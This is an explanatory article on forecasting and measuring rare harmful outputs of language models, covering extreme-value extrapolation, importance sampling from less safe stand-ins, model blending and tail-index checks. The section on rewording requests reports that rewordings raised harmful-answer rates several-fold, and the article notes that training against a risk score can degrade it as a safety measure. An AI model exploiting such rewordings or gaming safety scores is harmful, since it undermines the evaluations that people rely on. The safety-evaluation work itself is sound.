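### Extending a line from the ten worst prompts

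Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested models on 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast what would happen with tens of thousands. If p₁ to pₙ are the harm probabilities of n prompts, they forecast three quantities:

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

behaviour frequency = share of prompts with p above a chosen cutoff

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

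Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output is harmful when the model answers each prompt once. The three measures can differ greatly, as in these two made-up sets of 10,000 prompts.

| | Every prompt has a 0.01% chance of harm | One prompt has a 90% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency (cutoff of 50%) | 0% | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

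No prompt in the first set works reliably, but someone who tries them all will probably get a harmful answer.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

This spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero. One in ten billion becomes −3.1, 1% becomes −1.5 and 90% becomes 2.3. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

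log(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

Setting the share to 1/n gives −(log n + b) / a, the score that one prompt in n should exceed. This score is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose a test of 999 prompts has a highest score of −2.0 and a tenth-highest of −2.4. About 0.1% of prompts should score above −2.0 and 1% above −2.4, so the score rises by 0.4 each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If the eight scores in between fit this trend and the trend continues, one prompt in 100,000 should score above −1.2. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives the worst prompt in the test a 0.06% chance of causing harm, and the worst of 100,000 an expected chance of about 3.6%.

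The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value follows one of three patterns as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expect it here because a language model's errors shrink along a regular curve as it trains for longer, and they suggest that searching through more prompts may work similarly. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only checking its forecasts can show whether it works.

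### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the base models behind them. In most tests, they measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording.

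Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000.

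The forecast was too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The main alternative, a distributional estimate like those described earlier, fitted a normal distribution to all the scores and was too low 72% of the time.

| Average error, in orders of magnitude | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
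|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 3.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 5,000. A curve fitted to all the scores mostly describes ordinary prompts, and in this case it described the rare ones poorly.

In a smaller experiment that measured something closer to real harm, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of dangerous information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst. But these forecasts were easier to make, because they extended to at most 10,000 prompts and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred answers per prompt.

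The method's line depends on only ten scores, so one or two unusual prompts can tilt it. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to what works. They also checked the method only on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but that would mean extrapolating from a test of 1,000 prompts to a deployment at least a million times as large.

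### Kinds of prompt that the test missed

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, keeping only those marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. Jones and colleagues' prompts probably suited the method better, because one model wrote them all from similar instructions.

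Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions. The line has to stay straight far beyond the test, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. The second assumption fails when a kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If r is the share of prompts of that kind, m the size of the test and n the size of the deployment, then

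chance that only the deployment includes it = (1 − r)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of that kind, while a deployment of a million prompts would include about 100. If the other prompts provide no information about this kind, no method of extrapolating from them will help.

Chance causes errors even when both assumptions hold. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a line fitted to the ten highest scores then tends to give too high a forecast. This may be why about two thirds of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high.

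Their own remedy is to train the model until its worst results are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, and recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

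### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

Forecasts like these need a harm probability for each prompt, and measuring it by direct sampling takes many answers. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers for each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million per model. Even so, a request with no harmful answer in 10,000 could have a harm probability of up to 0.03%.

Importance sampling reduces the cost. The evaluator samples answers from a stand-in, a version of the model that produces harm more often, and then corrects for the difference by giving each harmful answer a weight:

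weight = probability of the answer under the real model / probability under the stand-in

estimated harm probability = sum of the harmful answers' weights / number of answers sampled

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the stand-in gives it once in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the stand-in, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in 100,000. Direct sampling would take about ten million answers to find 100 harmful ones.

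In practice, weights vary from answer to answer. If the stand-in behaves very differently from the real model, a few answers can account for most of the total weight, which makes the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a stand-in that produced harm often but otherwise stayed close to the real model.

Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The reduction was also larger for rarer behaviour. Of two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, importance sampling helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

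The method could be checked only where direct sampling had found some harm, so the check left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000. Some of the method's estimates are far below one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is about five in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by direct sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

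### Rewording a request

A probability of harm applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safeguards. Some rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

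The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so a direct check was important. The check covered 100 of the requests, with 100 answers sampled for each request's original wording and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | With the worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

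The increases are real, and they mean that an evaluator who tests one wording of each request can badly underestimate what users will encounter.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk from new prompts. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and treated the rest as deployment. For any level t of harm probability,

chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t = 1 − (share of test prompts at or below t)ⁿ

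If 0.1% of the test prompts exceed t, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does is 63%. The predictions were close to the actual results, but the test was easy. Because the split was random, nearly every request had some of its rewordings in the test set, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already there. The formula also doesn't extrapolate. If no test prompt exceeds t, it gives a chance of zero for any number of new prompts.

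### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a forum post from May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant in a range of proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the rate fell in roughly a straight line as the blends approached the original model. They fitted a line to the blends that complied less than half the time and extended it to the original model to estimate its rate.

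They tested this on requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would always refuse. Their method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling.

This result has limited scope. The test measures only whether a method ranks requests correctly, so a method could do well even if all its probabilities were ten times too high. The importance sampling in the comparison also used the less safe variant as it was, without Angell and colleagues' search for a better stand-in. Pernice and Aranguri note that their method needs a variant in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere.

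In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared the two approaches by estimating how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code and checking each estimate against a separate direct count. Their own method also extrapolates, but from a single batch of about 1,000 outputs. It needs only one blend because the probabilities of the failed outputs in the batch show how quickly the failure rate changes between blends. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count.

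The next table shows four of the harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count exactly. The last column gives the share of the real model's failures that also appeared in the batch from the less safe blend.

| Failure rate by direct count | Extrapolated estimate | Reweighted estimate | Failures also in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
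| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 100% |

Reweighting was very accurate when the less safe blend made the same mistakes as the real model. When the blend made different mistakes, the reweighted estimate could be nearly 80 times too low, because reweighting can't account for a failure that never appears in the batch. Extrapolation did better in those cases but also had large errors. An evaluator wouldn't know which case applied, because calculating the last column requires the large direct count that these methods are meant to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report the extrapolated estimate and use the reweighted one as a cross-check.

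Some methods don't need a less safe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but keep shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten.

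### Fitting a curve to the highest harm scores

An evaluator could also skip harm probabilities and extrapolate from the harm scores themselves. The standard method in extreme value theory is peaks over threshold. The evaluator chooses a high threshold, keeps only the scores above it, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

share of these amounts larger than y = (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

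Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index, which describes how slowly the tail falls off. A negative index means the scores have an upper limit. An index of zero means the tail falls off exponentially, and a positive index means it falls off more slowly, so extreme scores are more common. If σ is 1, one amount in 1,000 is larger than 1.9 when ξ is −0.5, larger than 6.9 when ξ is 0, and larger than 61 when ξ is 0.5.

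In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether the tail index can reveal a difference between two models with the same mean and the same tail mean. Before the main runs, Zhou set five checks that a pair of models must pass.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal tail means (worst 10%) | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 |
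| Sample size | At least 500 scores above the threshold for each model |
| Fit | A statistical test does not reject the fitted curve |
| Stability | The index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points |

If a pair passes all five, the two tail indices must also differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals must not overlap.

The sample has to be large because the index is hard to estimate. To detect a difference of Δ at the 5% significance level with 80% probability, each model needs at least this many scores above the threshold:

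2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

Detecting a difference of 0.10 when the index is near zero takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold. If the threshold is at P95, only one output in 20 exceeds it, so the evaluator needs 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 125,600. These numbers are minimums. In simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, a true difference of 0.10 met Zhou's two final criteria less than half the time.

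### Where should the tail begin?

The threshold needs to be high enough to exclude most ordinary outputs, which the curve is not meant to describe, but low enough to leave enough scores for a useful estimate. The standard error of the tail index, ξ, is about (1 + ξ) / √k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 30,000 outputs and an index near zero, the standard error is 0.03 for a threshold at P95, 0.06 at P99 and 0.18 at P99.9.

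The same formula shows how much Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on their straight line, which assumes that the tail index of their transformed scores is exactly zero. If they had estimated the index from ten scores instead, the standard error would have been about 0.3, so ten scores can't distinguish an index of zero from one of 0.3 or −0.3. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts was a 3.6% chance of harm. With the same slope at the tenth-highest score, the forecast would be 82% if the index were 0.3 and 0.13% if it were −0.3.

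### Three false findings

Zhou tested four open models of different sizes on 30,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with one output per prompt. Detoxify, a classifier, scored the toxicity of each output as a probability from 0 to 1. The checks flagged three results that might otherwise have been published.

The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which compared a model with a copy that had random noise added to its input. The tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fitted curves passed the statistical test. But each condition had only 100 scores above the threshold, and with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot's 95% intervals had also overlapped widely, which might have made a careful reader suspicious of the difference.

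The second came from the scale, because Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1 and very toxic outputs pile up just below that limit. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models, 14% of the scores above P99 were higher than 0.9. At P95, the fitted indices for the four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail, but a score with an upper limit can't have one. The test rejected the fitted curve for three of the four models. At P99, the index for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01, which reflects the pile-up at the limit.

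Zhou's remedy was to stretch the scale with the logit transformation:

new score = log(score / (1 − score))

This turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, so scores near the limit no longer bunch together. At P99, the curves then fitted all four models, with indices between −0.18 and 0. Stretching a scale changes the tail index, so these values describe the tail's shape on the new scale, though Zhou calls it the true shape. The transformation wouldn't help with a ten-point rubric, where the worst outputs all score exactly 10 and would still be tied.

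The third false finding appeared after this correction. Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds, from P95 to P99. At P97 alone, one pair passed the first four checks and both final criteria, with a difference of 0.139. But the index for one of the two models, Qwen2.5-3B, had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, which was larger than the difference, so the pair failed the stability check. An evaluator who looked only at P97 would have seen a clear result, so Zhou recommends plotting the index over a range of thresholds instead of reporting it at one.

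### How far the criticism reaches

None of the six pairs of models met all the requirements. This is limited evidence against the tail index because only one pair had means and tail means similar enough to compare. That pair's indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou also chose the P99 threshold for the final comparison after seeing the data. With 30,000 prompts, P99 leaves about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 required by the sample-size check. By Zhou's formula, a sample of 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more.

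Zhou doesn't conclude that peaks over threshold is unsuitable for language models. The study used only one set of prompts, and although scoring the outputs a second way led to the same verdict, the curve didn't fit those scores at all. The study also has no real case where the tail index reveals something new, so it shows that the checks can reject false findings but not that a true one would pass them outside a simulation. It didn't test importance sampling, which doesn't involve fitting a tail, or forecasts of query-level harm probabilities.

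Tail means remain usable because they don't depend on the tail index. A tail mean averages observed scores, so it requires no fitted curve and no guess about worse outputs. Zhou considers it the appropriate choice for data like these, where the index added nothing. But tail means can be hard to tell apart when scores pile up at a limit, as happened in SHARP without the logarithm, and they cover only the levels of harm that the sample reached.
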